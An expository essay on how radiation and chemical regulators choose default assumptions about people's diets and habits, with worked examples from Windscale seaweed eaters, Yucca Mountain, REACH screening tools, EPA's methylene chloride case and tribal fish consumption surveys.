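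When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set out to compile data for an Asian reference man, it noted that decisions such as whether to restrict foods require information on the population's diet as well as its anatomy.

For many years ICRP dealt with habits through the "critical group", a fairly uniform set of people whose location and habits made them representative of those who would receive the highest doses from a source. Assessors compared the group's average dose with the limit. ICRP accepted that some members would receive somewhat more than the limit, and considered the extra risk minor at such low doses.

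How far the most exposed member's dose exceeds the group's average depends on how uniform the group is. An American committee that applied the concept to nuclear waste allowed a range of about a factor of ten between the lowest and highest risk in the group, and put the average at about a third of the highest. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale gives the same fraction, since for doses ranging from 1 to 10 it is √10, or about 3.2. So when the group's average equals the limit, its most exposed member could be receiving about three times the limit.

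In Publication 101 (2006), ICRP replaced the critical group with a single "representative person". ICRPaedia's *Representative person* (2019) defines this as someone whose dose is representative of the most highly exposed people, "excluding extreme habits". ICRP explained in a consultation draft that the new guidance builds on the critical group, and that the representative individual is meant for checking compliance with a limit on one source.

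In a single calculation, assessors can give the representative person either the average habits of the critical group or the 95th percentile of national or regional data, according to slides from the drafting stage (ICRP, 2004). If assessors simulate the population instead, ICRP wants a probability of less than about 5% that someone picked at random receives a higher dose than the representative person. The representative person's dose then covers about 95% of the population by construction, provided that the simulated habits are right.

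The critical-group average and the national percentile can differ greatly. A national percentile works reasonably well for food that almost everyone eats, like milk. If only one person in a thousand eats a food, its 95th percentile in a national survey is zero. The assessor then has to find the people who do eat it, and in Britain they lived hundreds of kilometres from the source.

### The seaweed eaters

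In May 1952 the Windscale nuclear site (now Sellafield), on the Cumberland coast, began discharging radioactive liquid into the Irish Sea. *Radioactivity studies in Lowestoft* (Hunt, 1997) recounts how scientists from the British fisheries ministry had spent nearly five years preparing for it. They irradiated trout, tagged fish off the coast to learn how long they stayed in the area, and worked with colleagues who released dye to see how fast the effluent would spread. They then estimated how much waste Windscale could release without making fish dangerous to eat. Nobody was sure of these estimates, and the scientists regarded the first discharges as an experiment.

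As monitoring continued, scientists learned that an important exposure route was *Porphyra*, an edible seaweed that strongly absorbs the radioactive metal ruthenium-106. Gatherers picked it on the Cumberland coast and sent it to South Wales, where people made it into a dish called laverbread. Investigators traced this trade and measured how much people ate. A survey limited to people living near the nuclear plant would have found the gatherers but could have missed the people in South Wales who ate the seaweed.

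Woodhead (1980), in *Marine disposal of radioactive wastes*, reports that early investigators considered numerous routes and found only three that could lead to significant exposure: seaweed, fish, and contaminated sediment on beaches. Seaweed was the most restrictive. The regulators could then work backwards from the heaviest eaters to the pipe:

permitted discharge = permitted intake ÷ (seawater concentration per unit discharged × concentration factor × amount eaten)

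The concentration factor is the ratio between the radioactivity in a kilogram of seaweed and in a kilogram of seawater. Suppose each gigabecquerel that the plant discharges per day adds 0.01 becquerels to a kilogram of seawater, and that the seaweed concentrates this a thousandfold, to 10 becquerels per kilogram. Someone who eats 200 grams a day then takes in 2 becquerels. If the permitted intake is 1,000 becquerels a day, the plant may discharge 500 gigabecquerels. Had the regulators assumed 20 grams a day, they would have allowed 5,000, and the heavy eaters would have taken in ten times the permitted amount. (All these numbers are invented.)

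The fisheries scientists could have avoided questions about diet by using what Woodhead calls the specific activity approach, which compares the radioactive form of an element with the stable form already in the sea. If one atom of caesium in a million is radioactive in the water, and living things treat both forms alike, then no more than one in a million will be radioactive in a fish or in the person who eats it, however much fish they eat. An assessor needs to know some chemistry and how the water dilutes the discharge, but can ignore human habits.

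This method comes closer than any other in radiation protection to replacing behavioral data with physics, but it works only for some substances. Plutonium and americium have no stable form to compare with. In coastal water, newly released material may not have mixed fully with what was already there. For substances that mainly irradiate the gut as they pass through, such as ruthenium-106, the dose depends on how much a person swallows. The method also does not cover radiation from sediment to someone walking on a beach. Woodhead describes an even simpler method, which sets a fixed limit on concentrations in the discharge itself. It needs large safety factors, which can force a plant to spend money for little benefit and in a few cases could still be too small.

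The British regulators therefore continued to survey people. Estimated doses to laverbread eaters in South Wales between 1962 and 1967 ranged from 4 to 7 millisieverts a year, several times their dose from natural background radiation but within the limits ICRP then recommended. The work on the seaweed lasted about 20 years, until the collectors retired, the railway line closed, and sending Cumberland seaweed to Wales was no longer profitable.

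The critical group changed as a result. In the 1970s the highest doses, about 1 to 2 millisieverts a year, went to fishermen and local residents who ate seafood from near the plant. During the recession of 1980 people ate more molluscs, especially winkles, and the estimated dose to the heaviest seafood eaters peaked at 3.5 millisieverts in 1981. Changes in the discharges explain part of this shift, but the laverbread route ended for reasons that had nothing to do with the plant and that nobody could have predicted from the chemistry of seaweed.

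If a regulator had made the laverbread eater of 1965 a permanent default, the limit would have continued to protect people who had since begun getting their seaweed elsewhere. It would have protected the fishermen only incidentally, because a limit calculated from ruthenium in seaweed restricts ruthenium, and much of the dose from fish came from caesium.

Surveys near nuclear sites became standard practice in Britain. In a 2003 survey around a radiochemicals plant in Cardiff, CEFAS, the government's fisheries science agency, recorded how many kilograms or litres of each food adults and children consumed in a year and how many hours they spent in places where they could be exposed to radiation. CEFAS surveyors interview people and sometimes ask them to keep diaries. The surveys depend on people's willingness to take part, and fishermen may not want to reveal where they fish. Near Sellafield,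 scientists checked the survey results by measuring the caesium in people's bodies.

### Yucca Mountain

No one can survey people who will be exposed 100,000 years from now. The United States faced this problem at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the Department of Energy (DOE) planned to bury high-level nuclear waste. In 1992 Congress told EPA to write a safety standard for the site based on the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy's committee published its advice in the National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995).

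The National Academy of Sciences' *Executive Summary* concludes that scientists can put bounds on how waste buried in the mountain will move through rock and water for about a million years, even allowing for earthquakes, volcanoes and ice ages. The greatest risk might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial, but the committee found no scientific basis for predicting the society that would be living there at the time.

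The committee argued from how fast habits had already changed. A hundred years earlier, nobody had the technology to drill for and pump water from as deep as it lies under Yucca Mountain. Most Americans had farmed and grown their own food, but by 1995 only a few percent of the workforce farmed and most people ate food from elsewhere. Over a million years, many different societies might occupy the area. The repository would hardly affect people if the land stayed empty or if they routinely tested and treated their water, but they would receive a dose if they drilled wells into contaminated water and irrigated their crops with it. The committee could say only that both cases were possible.

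The National Academy of Sciences rejected the idea that a standard could avoid assumptions about people by, for instance, limiting how much radioactive material may leave the repository. EPA had set such limits in an earlier rule, apparently by working back from average doses to large populations, so the limits still depended on assumptions about people.

The committee concluded that somebody had to choose a scenario and that any choice was "likely to be arbitrary". It wanted EPA to choose through a public process, because a scenario from DOE would look as if DOE had picked it to get the result it wanted. The reasoning resembles the case for having someone other than an AI system set the assumptions about how people use its pipe coating. The committee also advised against using a large number of scenarios, since EPA and DOE would then seem to be claiming to have covered every reasonable future.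 And it did not want EPA to know the scenario when deciding what level of risk was acceptable, in case the scenario influenced that decision.

The committee members disagreed about which imaginary person to use. Most preferred a statistical method that would use soil, slope, depth to water and growing season to estimate where farmers were likely to settle. A computer would simulate many possible paths of contaminated water, find the most exposed farmers for each, and average their risks. The alternative was a subsistence farmer who lives where the water is most contaminated, drinks only that water and grows all his food with it. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the committee, insisted on the subsistence farmer as the most cautious choice. In *National Academy of Sciences Research Council Issues Recommendations on Yucca Mountain Health* (1995), he pointed out that Sweden, Switzerland,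 England and Canada all used this approach, and asked why the committee had departed from it. His colleagues objected that it might place a farmer where nobody could farm.

EPA issued the standard in June 2001, in the Federal Register's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001). It created a "reasonably maximally exposed individual", a name close to that of the reasonable maximum exposure at contaminated sites. The version in force in August 2026, in eCFR's *Individual-Protection Standard*, gives this person three characteristics:

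- The person lives above the highest concentration of radioactive material in the contaminated groundwater, outside the controlled area around the repository.
- The person has the diet and living style of the people who now reside in the town of Amargosa Valley, Nevada. DOE must survey them and use the average values.
- The person drinks 2 litres of water a day from wells at that location.

DOE must show that the reference person would receive no more than 150 microsieverts a year for the first 10,000 years, and no more than 1 millisievert a year after that, for as long as the geology remains stable. A separate section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *How must DOE take into account the changes that will occur* (2013), requires DOE to vary the geology, hydrology and climate over time but hold society, human biology and technology constant.

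The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which would license the repository, added another habit. NRC's *Required characteristics of the reasonably maximally exposed individual* bases the concentration in the well water on an annual demand of 3,000 acre-feet, or about 3.7 billion litres. If everything that escapes in a year dissolves in that volume, a person who drinks 730 litres a year swallows about one five-millionth of what escaped. Halving the assumed demand would double the concentration and the dose. The assumed water use of a future farming community therefore affects the result as strongly as the leak rate of the waste containers.

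### Coverage of people who do not yet exist

The rule is good at what the committee wanted from it. Two teams that agree on the geology should calculate nearly the same dose, and DOE can't improve its case by imagining people who drink less. Engineers can also compare designs without arguing about the eating habits of the distant future. (NRC suspended the licensing proceedings in 2011, before they had produced a decision, so the rule has never served its final purpose.)

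Nobody knows how well the rule will protect people near Yucca Mountain, because nobody can say how many will live there in 100,000 years or what they will do. Suppose the repository exactly meets the early limit, and all 150 microsieverts come from drinking water. If a later community pumps a tenth of the assumed volume, still captures all the escaping material, and drinks 4 litres per person a day, each person would receive 3 millisieverts, 20 times the limit. If the community pipes its water in from another valley, they would receive nothing. The rule contains no probabilities for these cases because the committee found no sound way to assign them.

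The reference individual's habits are not an upper limit even for people living now. DOE has to use the average diet in Amargosa Valley, and some residents must eat more local produce than average. The assumption that the person lives above the most contaminated water makes up for some of this. But it applies only outside the controlled area, and the National Academy of Sciences saw no scientific basis for assuming that people can be kept out of such a zone in the far future. Under the kind of standard it recommended, the Academy also saw no practical purpose in excluding anything beyond the ground directly above the waste.

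The committee took a similar approach to the possibility that someone might drill into the repository itself. It could not estimate how often this would happen, so it recommended that EPA specify a typical case and have DOE calculate the consequences. It also recommended keeping the result separate from the main risk assessment. The committee wanted to learn how well the repository would withstand a borehole, without claiming that one was likely. It likewise described the imaginary resident as a framework for evaluating the repository rather than a forecast.

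Yucca Mountain is a strong precedent for fixing habits by rule when they can't be known, but a weaker one for ignoring habits that could be measured. Most future users of a pipe coating are already alive, and surveyors can ask them how much water they drink. Even the Yucca Mountain rule requires DOE to survey Amargosa Valley residents about what they eat.

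## Worst-case screening and what follows when a substance fails

Surveys like the one in Amargosa Valley take time and money, and regulators deal with thousands of substances. Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, companies have to register every substance they make or import in amounts above one tonne a year. From ten tonnes a year they also have to assess its safety, and if the substance has a hazard classification, they have to estimate people's exposure in every identified use. Companies can start with simple "tier 1" tools, which are designed to give estimates higher than real workplace measurements (Schlueter and Tischer, 2020, *Validity of Tier 1 Modelling Tools and Impacts on Exposure Assessments*). Only the uses that fail this screening need more work.

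This approach is called worst-case screening, and it works as an algorithm:

1. Choose high values for how much of the product people use, how often and for how long.
2. Calculate the exposure that these values would give.
3. Divide the result by the exposure that toxicologists consider safe.
4. If the ratio is 1 or less, accept the use and stop.
5. If the ratio is above 1, replace an assumption with data and go back to step 2, or restrict the use until it passes.

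If 900 of 1,000 uses pass after an hour's calculation each, assessors can spend their time on the remaining hundred. REACH guidance also lets a company respond to a failed screening by testing the substance's toxicity further, since better data might raise the safe level. Schlueter and Tischer describe a case study in which Vink and colleagues compared modelled and measured exposures to the solvent 1-methoxypropan-2-ol. The modelled exposures varied so much that Vink and colleagues concluded that realistic exposure data may often be a better investment than toxicity studies.

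### Why the test is one-sided

A substance passes the screen when the exposure the assessor calculates is no higher than the safe level. A pass shows that everyone is safe only if nobody's actual exposure exceeds the calculated one. The calculation can't establish this because actual exposure depends on what people do, so a pass is only as reliable as the knowledge behind the assumed behavior.

When a substance fails the screen, its assumed exposure is above the safe level, but its actual exposure may not be. Suppose an assessor assumes that people use a litre of a cleaning product a day, and the calculated exposure is five times the safe level. If the heaviest user uses only 50 millilitres a day, and exposure is proportional to use, that person's exposure is a quarter of the safe level, so the product isn't dangerous even though it failed.

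A mistaken fail is also more likely to be found than a mistaken pass, because the manufacturer wants to sell the product and so has a reason to look again. After a mistaken pass, the assessor stops, and the error may stay hidden until people fall ill or somebody happens to measure their exposure.

### Pesticides in food

Food regulators have a screening calculation called the theoretical maximum daily intake, which the World Health Organization set out in guidelines for pesticide residues. For each food, the assessor multiplies the highest residue the law allows by the amount people eat, and then adds up the results:

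theoretical maximum daily intake = Σ (legal residue limit × amount eaten per day)

To estimate dietary intake of a pesticide, the assessor assumes that farmers treated every crop for which it is approved, that every item carries the maximum legal residue, and that washing, peeling and cooking remove none of it. The assessor then compares the estimate with the acceptable daily intake, the amount that toxicologists think a person can take in every day for life without appreciable risk.

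Suppose the acceptable intake of a pesticide is 0.01 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 0.6 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram adult. With three foods and invented figures, the screening looks like this:

| Food | Eaten per day | Legal limit | Intake at the limit | Median residue in field trials | Intake at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 0.30 kg | 1 mg/kg | 0.30 mg | 0.2 mg/kg | 0.06 mg |
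| Apples | 0.10 kg | 3 mg/kg | 0.30 mg | 0.5 mg/kg | 0.05 mg |
| Tomatoes | 0.15 kg | 2 mg/kg | 0.30 mg | 0.4 mg/kg | 0.06 mg |
| Total | | | 0.90 mg | | 0.17 mg |

If residues are at the legal limits, the intake is 150% of the acceptable amount, so the pesticide fails. The assessor then replaces the limits with the median residues from field trials, and the intake falls to 28%, so the pesticide passes. This change requires only knowledge of chemistry and agriculture, with no new information about the people eating the food.

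However, the word "maximum" in the name refers only to the residue. The amounts eaten are averages for a region, which assessors derive largely from food-supply statistics. Someone who eats a kilogram of apples a day would take in 3 milligrams from the apples alone if they all carried the legal limit. (For pesticides that can do harm within a day, assessors do a separate calculation with a very large portion, the 97.5th percentile among people who eat the food.)

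In practice, assuming high residues compensates for assuming an average diet. In the example, the estimated intake is about five times as high at the legal limits as at the median residues. So if a pesticide passes at the legal limits and real residues are near the medians, it also passes for people who eat up to about five times the average amount of everything.

Replacing the limits with medians removes this hidden protection. At median residues, the apple eater gets 0.5 milligrams from apples and 0.12 from the other two foods, for a total slightly above the acceptable 0.6, even though the pesticide now passes by a comfortable margin. The new residue figures are more accurate, but the old ones were high enough to also protect people with unusual diets. An assessor who wants to keep protecting those people needs to know how much they eat.

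### The ECETOC tool

For exposure at work, a common tier 1 tool under REACH is the Targeted Risk Assessment, which comes from ECETOC, a research centre that chemical companies finance. The user first chooses a process category, a standard code for a type of task. PROC 10, for example, covers applying glue or paint with a roller or brush. The tool then gives an initial estimate of the concentration in the air. According to *How to Obtain a Reliable Estimate of Occupational Exposure*, the initial estimates come from an older model called EASE, which ECETOC adapted in the light of later experience. The rest is multiplication:

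exposure = initial estimate × duration factor × ventilation factor × respirator factor × concentration factor

The last factor adjusts for the substance's concentration in the mixture. The duration factors are cautious. A task of one to four hours counts as 0.6 of a full shift, and one of 15 minutes to an hour counts as 0.2, though an hour is only 0.125 of an eight-hour shift.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a solvent-based glue to workshops. For a worker who brushes it on all day without special ventilation, the tool estimates 100 parts per million (ppm) of solvent in the air. The safe level is 40 ppm, so the ratio is 2.5 and the glue fails (these concentrations are also invented). Suppose the manufacturer's chemists then measure how fast the solvent evaporates, and the result only confirms the estimate. They still can't learn how long people spend gluing by testing the glue.

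So the manufacturer sends someone to visit customers and finds that furniture makers use the glue for about 40 minutes a day. With the duration factor of 0.2, their exposure is 20 ppm and the glue passes. Shoe repairers use it all day, so for them the failing result was correct. The manufacturer can sell to furniture makers as planned and require shoe repairers to install an extraction hood. If the hood removes 80% of the vapor, the repairers' exposure also falls to 20 ppm.

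The manufacturer could have skipped the visits and printed "use for no more than one hour a day" on the tin. This would have the same effect in the tool as the data on furniture makers. But the manufacturer would then be assuming that people follow the label instead of assuming how long they work, and a shoe repairer who ignored it would still breathe 100 ppm.

Regulators' exposure estimates for consumer products also depend on people's habits. In a 2019 draft evaluation of methylene chloride, a solvent in paint removers and adhesives, EPA calculated exposure for several intensities of use. It generally found short-term risks to consumers at medium and high intensity, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA Evaluates Methylene Chloride*.

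### How the tools compare with measurements

A pass is meaningful only if the tool's estimates are higher than most real exposures. Version 2 of the ECETOC tool is supposed to give the 90th percentile of exposure for a task, and version 3 the 75th. Even if version 3 works perfectly, a quarter of exposures should be higher than its estimate.

This matters most when a use only just passes. Suppose exposures in a task are lognormal and the standard deviation of their logarithms is 1. The 95th percentile is then about 2.6 times the 75th. If version 3 gives a ratio of exactly 1, a quarter of exposures are above the safe level. The ratio would have to be 0.38 or lower to reduce that share to 5%, but readers can't tell these two cases apart if the report records only "pass".

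Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA) noted that developers had not extensively validated any of the workplace exposure models that the European Chemicals Agency recommended. It therefore funded the eteam project, which two research institutes in Edinburgh and Hannover carried out. The researchers collected existing exposure measurements from European and American workplaces, entered a description of each workplace into the models, and compared the estimates with the measurements.

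*Validation of Lower Tier Exposure Tools Used for REACH* (Van Tongeren, Lamb, Cherrie and colleagues, 2017) reports the main results, based on nearly 4,000 measurements, most of them for volatile liquids and powders. The exposure tools were "generally conservative", more so for powders than for volatile liquids, but they did not always reach the 75th or 90th percentile that REACH guidance requires. They were notably weak for pressing or forming material into tablets, pellets or granules, and for loading and unloading powders at non-dedicated facilities.

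BAuA's *Evaluation of Tier 1 Exposure Assessment Models under REACH (eteam) Project* graded the tools' conservatism by the share of measurements that exceeded the estimate. A share of up to 10% counted as high conservatism, 11% to 25% as medium, and more than 25% as low. The ECETOC tool was least conservative for metal abrasion. The results also depended on whether the workplace had local extraction and whether the user chose the industrial or the professional setting, a distinction REACH makes. The eteam researchers recommended that developers review the assumptions behind both inputs. They could not test the skin-contact estimates because the available measurements were unsuitable.

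Schlueter and Tischer review many smaller studies, and some of these found much larger gaps for the ECETOC tool:

| Where and what | Real exposure above the estimate |
|---|---|
| Japan, manufacturing with ethylbenzene | 3 of 52 tasks |
| Japan, painting with ethylbenzene | 27 of 85 tasks |
| Netherlands, laying acrylic floor coatings | 12 of 14 air samples |
| Sweden, several industries | 31% of exposures |

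All 27 of the underestimates for painting in Japan came from shipyards, where workers painted large sections of hull, mostly with rollers. The tool is therefore less reliable for shipyards than the overall figure suggests, and the manager of an ordinary paint shop could trust it more. In the Dutch study, 10 of the 14 samples exceeded the estimate even when the calculation assumed poorer ventilation and a higher temperature.

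The Swedish figure is worse than it looks because researchers at Lund University compared the tools' upper estimates with the geometric mean of the measurements, which is close to a typical worker's exposure. In nearly a third of cases, even typical exposure was above an estimate that should have covered most workers. The same comparison gave 17% for Stoffenmanager, a more detailed tool, and 3% for the still more detailed Advanced REACH Tool.

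In a more favorable test, researchers simulated a job with a toluene-based spray paint and sampled the air. The ECETOC estimate was 3.6 times the measured value. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that the tool can be cautious enough when the task matches its category. Polish researchers who studied solvents in factories found that the tool's categories didn't describe the actual workplaces precisely, and that it underestimated acetone exposure in a shoe factory.

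Korean researchers studying 51 cleaning jobs at 33 companies found that the ECETOC tool, Stoffenmanager and the Advanced REACH Tool all overestimated low exposures and underestimated high ones. Van Tongeren and colleagues found that most of the tools were less conservative where the *estimated* exposure was low. These results are compatible, because any imprecise tool would produce both. It will give low estimates to some heavily polluted workplaces, and those underestimates will appear both among the highest measurements and among the lowest estimates. This is unfortunate for screening because the uses with low estimates are the ones that pass.

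According to *Between-user reliability of Tier 1 exposure assessment tools used under REACH*, earlier studies suggested that results can also differ considerably between assessors. Each assessor has to decide which category a real job belongs to, and two people can reasonably disagree.

These percentages don't measure the share of dangerous uses that screening misses, because an exposure three times the estimate is still safe if the estimate was a tenth of the safe level. Many measurements in these studies are also old or came with poor descriptions of the workplace, so the researchers had to guess some inputs. *Evaluation of Exposure Assessment Tools under REACH*, a later American test, avoided much of this problem by constructing 53 exposure situations from well-described measurements in new field surveys. The results allowed conclusions only for volatile liquids and a few tasks. Version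 3 of the ECETOC tool again appeared less conservative than version 2, as expected from its lower percentile.

ECETOC responded to the reports of underestimates by reviewing the studies. According to *The ECETOC-Targeted Risk Assessment Tool for Worker Exposure Estimation*, the reviewers used only workplace scenarios with at least six measurements to determine where the tool is valid and where it may need changes. The requirement is sensible because one or two air samples provide little information about a percentile, but ECETOC is reviewing evidence against its own product.

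### American defaults for new chemicals

In the United States, EPA has to review a new chemical before anyone may manufacture it. Often the agency doesn't know what containers will carry it or how much will remain in a tank before workers clean it. In such cases EPA uses assumptions about releases and worker exposure. On 24 November 2025 it published the main ones in a single guide, as Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes Default Values Used in New Chemical Risk Assessments under TSCA* reports. (TSCA is the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals.)

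EPA took most of the numbers from existing sources, including its screening software (last updated in 2015), its descriptions of typical industrial processes, and similar documents by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The agency expects fewer companies to have to redo their submissions now that they can see the assumptions in advance. It also invited industries to send representative data that could improve the defaults.

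Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that handles such submissions, welcomed the guide but thought it left out the most important thing, which was what evidence would persuade EPA to depart from a default. The firm had seen EPA use the generic scenario even when companies supplied data on releases and exposure. It had also seen EPA choose assumptions more cautious than its own defaults. The firm isn't neutral, since its clients benefit from lower exposure estimates, but the weakness it describes is real. Step 5 of the screening algorithm can correct a mistaken fail only if the regulator will accept data, and companies have little reason to study their workers if they expect EPA to ignore the results.

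### "When it passes, stop"

EPA has applied similar reasoning to chemicals already on the market. More than two dozen are under evaluation, and the agency has yet to finish any of these reviews by its legal deadline. In June 2026 an American watchdog group, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, released an internal training video about a faster approach. In it, a senior science adviser, Anna Lowit, told roughly 80 staff members to study a chemical "until the answer is affirmative" and "when it passes, stop" (Borst, 2026, *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews*). Critics feared that the approach would sacrifice public safety and sound science for speed.

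Ending an assessment once a chemical passes the worst-case screen is ordinary tiered screening and a reasonable way to clear a backlog. If the assumptions are a true upper bound, more detailed work would only show that exposure is lower. EPA tells Superfund assessors not to run a population simulation unless the result might change the decision.

The instruction to continue "until the answer is affirmative" is riskier, though a short quotation can't show how staff will apply it. Suppose a use is in fact dangerous, and each refinement of the assessment has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. An assessor who makes one refinement has a 5% chance of error. An assessor who makes up to five, and stops at the first pass, has a chance of

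1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

if the errors are independent. Refinements usually share some data, so the real increase would be smaller, but the direction is the same. A fail gives the assessor another attempt and a pass ends the matter, so mistakes accumulate on the side of passing. Assessors could reduce the problem by deciding beforehand which refinements they will make and in what order. They could also check some of the passes against measurements, as eteam did.

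### Legal limits on caution

The federal government has also begun to restrict how cautious assumptions may be. Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directs agencies to be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are. It says they should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent to the decision. The order doesn't define a threshold for "highly unlikely", and the exception for pertinent assumptions could be read broadly.

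Screening deliberately uses unlikely assumptions. These do not harm the manufacturer when a chemical passes, because EPA imposes nothing. The order matters when a chemical fails and EPA wants to restrict a use without first replacing the worst-case assumption with data. The order therefore makes the data that step 5 calls for more important, and EPA has a weaker basis for acting if nobody collects them.

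A court went further in September 2026 in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, a case about the solvent methylene chloride. Much of the case depended on whether workers who handle the solvent wear protective equipment. EPA had taken opposite positions on this under two administrations. Its 2020 evaluation assumed that workers always had suitable equipment and used it, and still found an unreasonable risk in 47 of 53 uses. Environmental groups went to court because they thought this assumption was too optimistic. In their brief, which NRDC (2021) published, they argued that EPA had no substantial evidence that workers would be protected in this way and had misread the workplace safety rules.

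Under the next administration, EPA issued a new determination in 2022 that did not assume workers wore protective equipment and judged the chemical as a whole instead of use by use. On that basis, it banned most uses in 2024 and set strict exposure limits for the rest. Companies sued, and by May 2025 EPA had told the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the case, that it would no longer defend two of its legal positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025).

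The Fifth Circuit threw out both the rule and the determination on 15 September 2026. It held that wearing protective equipment is one of the "conditions of use" that the law requires EPA to consider. EPA had argued that workplace rules don't cover all workers and that some employers disobey them. The court called this speculation, according to the National Law Review's *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*. It also found the explanation contradictory, because EPA had changed its conclusion without changing its exposure assessments.

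The National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* explains that under the ruling, EPA must take protective equipment into account when substantial evidence in the record shows that workers use it. Companies and others had submitted such evidence in this case. The ruling does not require EPA to assume that every worker wears a respirator.

Neither of EPA's assumptions describes a workforce in which some people wear respirators and others don't. Suppose the air in 100 workshops contains 100 ppm of a solvent, the limit is 25 ppm, and a respirator cuts exposure to a tenth. If everyone wears one, exposure is 10 ppm and the use passes. If nobody does, exposure is four times the limit and the use fails. If only the workers in 80 of the shops wear respirators properly, they are well protected, but workers in the other 20 are breathing four times the limit. EPA could aim its inspections or restrictions at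 those 20 shops, but only if someone had checked where respirators were being worn.

Much of the court's other criticism concerned toxicology. EPA had set a short-term limit of 16 ppm, compared with 125 ppm in the existing workplace standard, based on a single study of twelve people. It had based its long-term limit of 2 ppm on one rat study and disregarded three human studies, according to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*. The court also objected to the safety margins and thought the results were closer to a precautionary principle than to the law's standard of "unreasonable risk". So the decision limits how cautious EPA can be in both halves of the screening ratio, the assumed exposure and the safe level.

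The court accepted screening more readily when it supported doing less. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted EPA to fully evaluate the risks to people who live next to plants that use the solvent. EPA had done only a screening assessment, which found that the new rule and other laws adequately addressed most of the risk. The court accepted this and said EPA may leave out some routes of exposure when the methods for studying them aren't developed. But the court had just thrown out the new rule, so part of the protection the screening relied on no longer existed.

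The parties had until 30 October 2026 to ask the Fifth Circuit to rehear the case and until 14 December to ask the Supreme Court to take it. The ruling binds the Fifth Circuit in a pending case on another solvent, perchloroethylene, but not the courts considering trichloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. In *The East Fork Decision*, Bergeson (2026) expects EPA to need strong justification to dismiss information in its records.

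The ruling may also affect new chemicals, because the law uses the same standard of unreasonable risk for them. EPA could have found out what workers handling methylene chloride were wearing, but nobody works with a new chemical yet. EPA will have to infer how workers will behave from people who handle similar substances, or keep using a default.

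## People whose real exposure is higher than the default

A default based on a good survey can still underestimate exposure for people who do what the scenario assumes, but more of it. If these people belong to a small group, missing them barely lowers the share of the whole population that the default covers.

Suppose that daily intake of some food is lognormal in the general population, with a median of 1 unit and a standard deviation of 1 for its logarithm. The 90th percentile is then 3.6 units, and a regulator adopts it as the default. Suppose also that one group has a median of 3 units and the same spread. The default lies only ln(3.6 ÷ 3), or 0.18, standard deviations above the middle of the group's curve, so it covers about 57% of them. If the group makes up 2% of the population, overall coverage is

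0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 57% ≈ 89%

A regulator who checked the default against the whole population would find that it covered 89% of people instead of 90%, and could easily attribute the difference to sampling error. Even if the default covered nobody in the group, it would still cover 88% of the population. A list of the people who exceed the default wouldn't draw attention to the group either, because in a town of 10,000 only about 85 of the roughly 1,065 people listed would belong to it. Yet one member in twenty would take in more than 15 units a day, over four times the default.

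### Fish and the limits on water pollution

American regulators need a default for fish when they limit toxic pollutants in rivers and lakes. For a pollutant with a known safe dose, the calculation is roughly

limit in the water = permitted daily intake ÷ (water drunk + fish eaten × bioaccumulation factor)

A pollutant's bioaccumulation factor is its concentration in a kilogram of fish divided by its concentration in a litre of the surrounding water. Suppose the factor is 1,000, and a person drinks 2 litres of water a day and should take in no more than 1 microgram of the pollutant a day. The limit for the water is then 118 nanograms per litre if the person eats 6.5 grams of fish a day, and 5.6 nanograms per litre if they eat 175 grams. For a pollutant that doesn't build up in fish, with a factor of 1, the same increase in fish eaten would lower the limit by only 8%.

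For years EPA assumed that people ate 6.5 grams of fish a day, or one 8-ounce portion every five weeks. The figure was an average from a national survey of food purchases in 1973 and 1974, so it was too low for people who ate a lot of fish. EPA raised its national default to 17.5 grams in 2000 and to 22 grams in 2015, both 90th percentiles from newer national surveys.

Four tribes with treaty rights to fish in the Columbia River basin, in the northwestern United States, doubted that the 6.5-gram figure was accurate for their members. Their joint fisheries body, the Columbia River Inter-Tribal Fish Commission, tested it with EPA's support and published the results in *A Fish Consumption Survey* (1994). The organizers randomly selected 744 adults from the patient lists of reservation health centers. They took similar numbers from each tribe and later weighted the answers by the tribes' sizes.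 Interviewers questioned only members of their own tribe and used foam models of fillets to help people estimate portions. They completed 513 interviews, a response rate of 69%.

The adults ate 58.7 grams of fish a day on average, nine times EPA's figure. The 95th percentile was about 170 grams and the 99th was 389. These figures include the 7% who ate no fish.

The ninefold difference somewhat overstates the gap, because EPA's 6.5 grams covered only freshwater and estuarine species, while the tribal survey counted all fish. The same purchase survey gave a national average of 14.3 grams for all fish, so the tribal average of 58.7 grams is about four times the national one. But the tribes' members got about 88% of their fish by catching it or from friends, ceremonies and tribal distributions, and the commission assumed that this fish came from the Columbia basin. Most of the 58.7 grams is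 therefore relevant for setting limits on that river.

Other features of the survey probably made the estimates too low. Most interviews took place in November, when people eat little fish and may remember eating less. When someone gave a range, the analysts recorded the lower end. They also discarded four adults' answers as unreasonably high. Four people are nearly 1% of the sample, so if those answers were true, the real 99th percentile is above 389 grams. The estimates could also be too high, because people who never eat fish may have seen little point in coming to an interview about it. The results also depended on how the question was asked. Fish eaters' answers about the ten species on the questionnaire add up to about 39 grams a day, compared with 63 when they described their fish meals in general. Species missing from the list could explain part of that gap.

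The table compares each default with the tribal figures. The margin is the default divided by a person's real intake. The last column uses the invented pollutant from above.

| Default (grams a day) | Margin for the average tribal adult | Margin at the tribal 95th percentile | Limit for the example pollutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 118 ng/L |
| 17.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 51 ng/L |
| 22 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 42 ng/L |
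| 175 | 3.0 | 1.03 | 5.6 ng/L |

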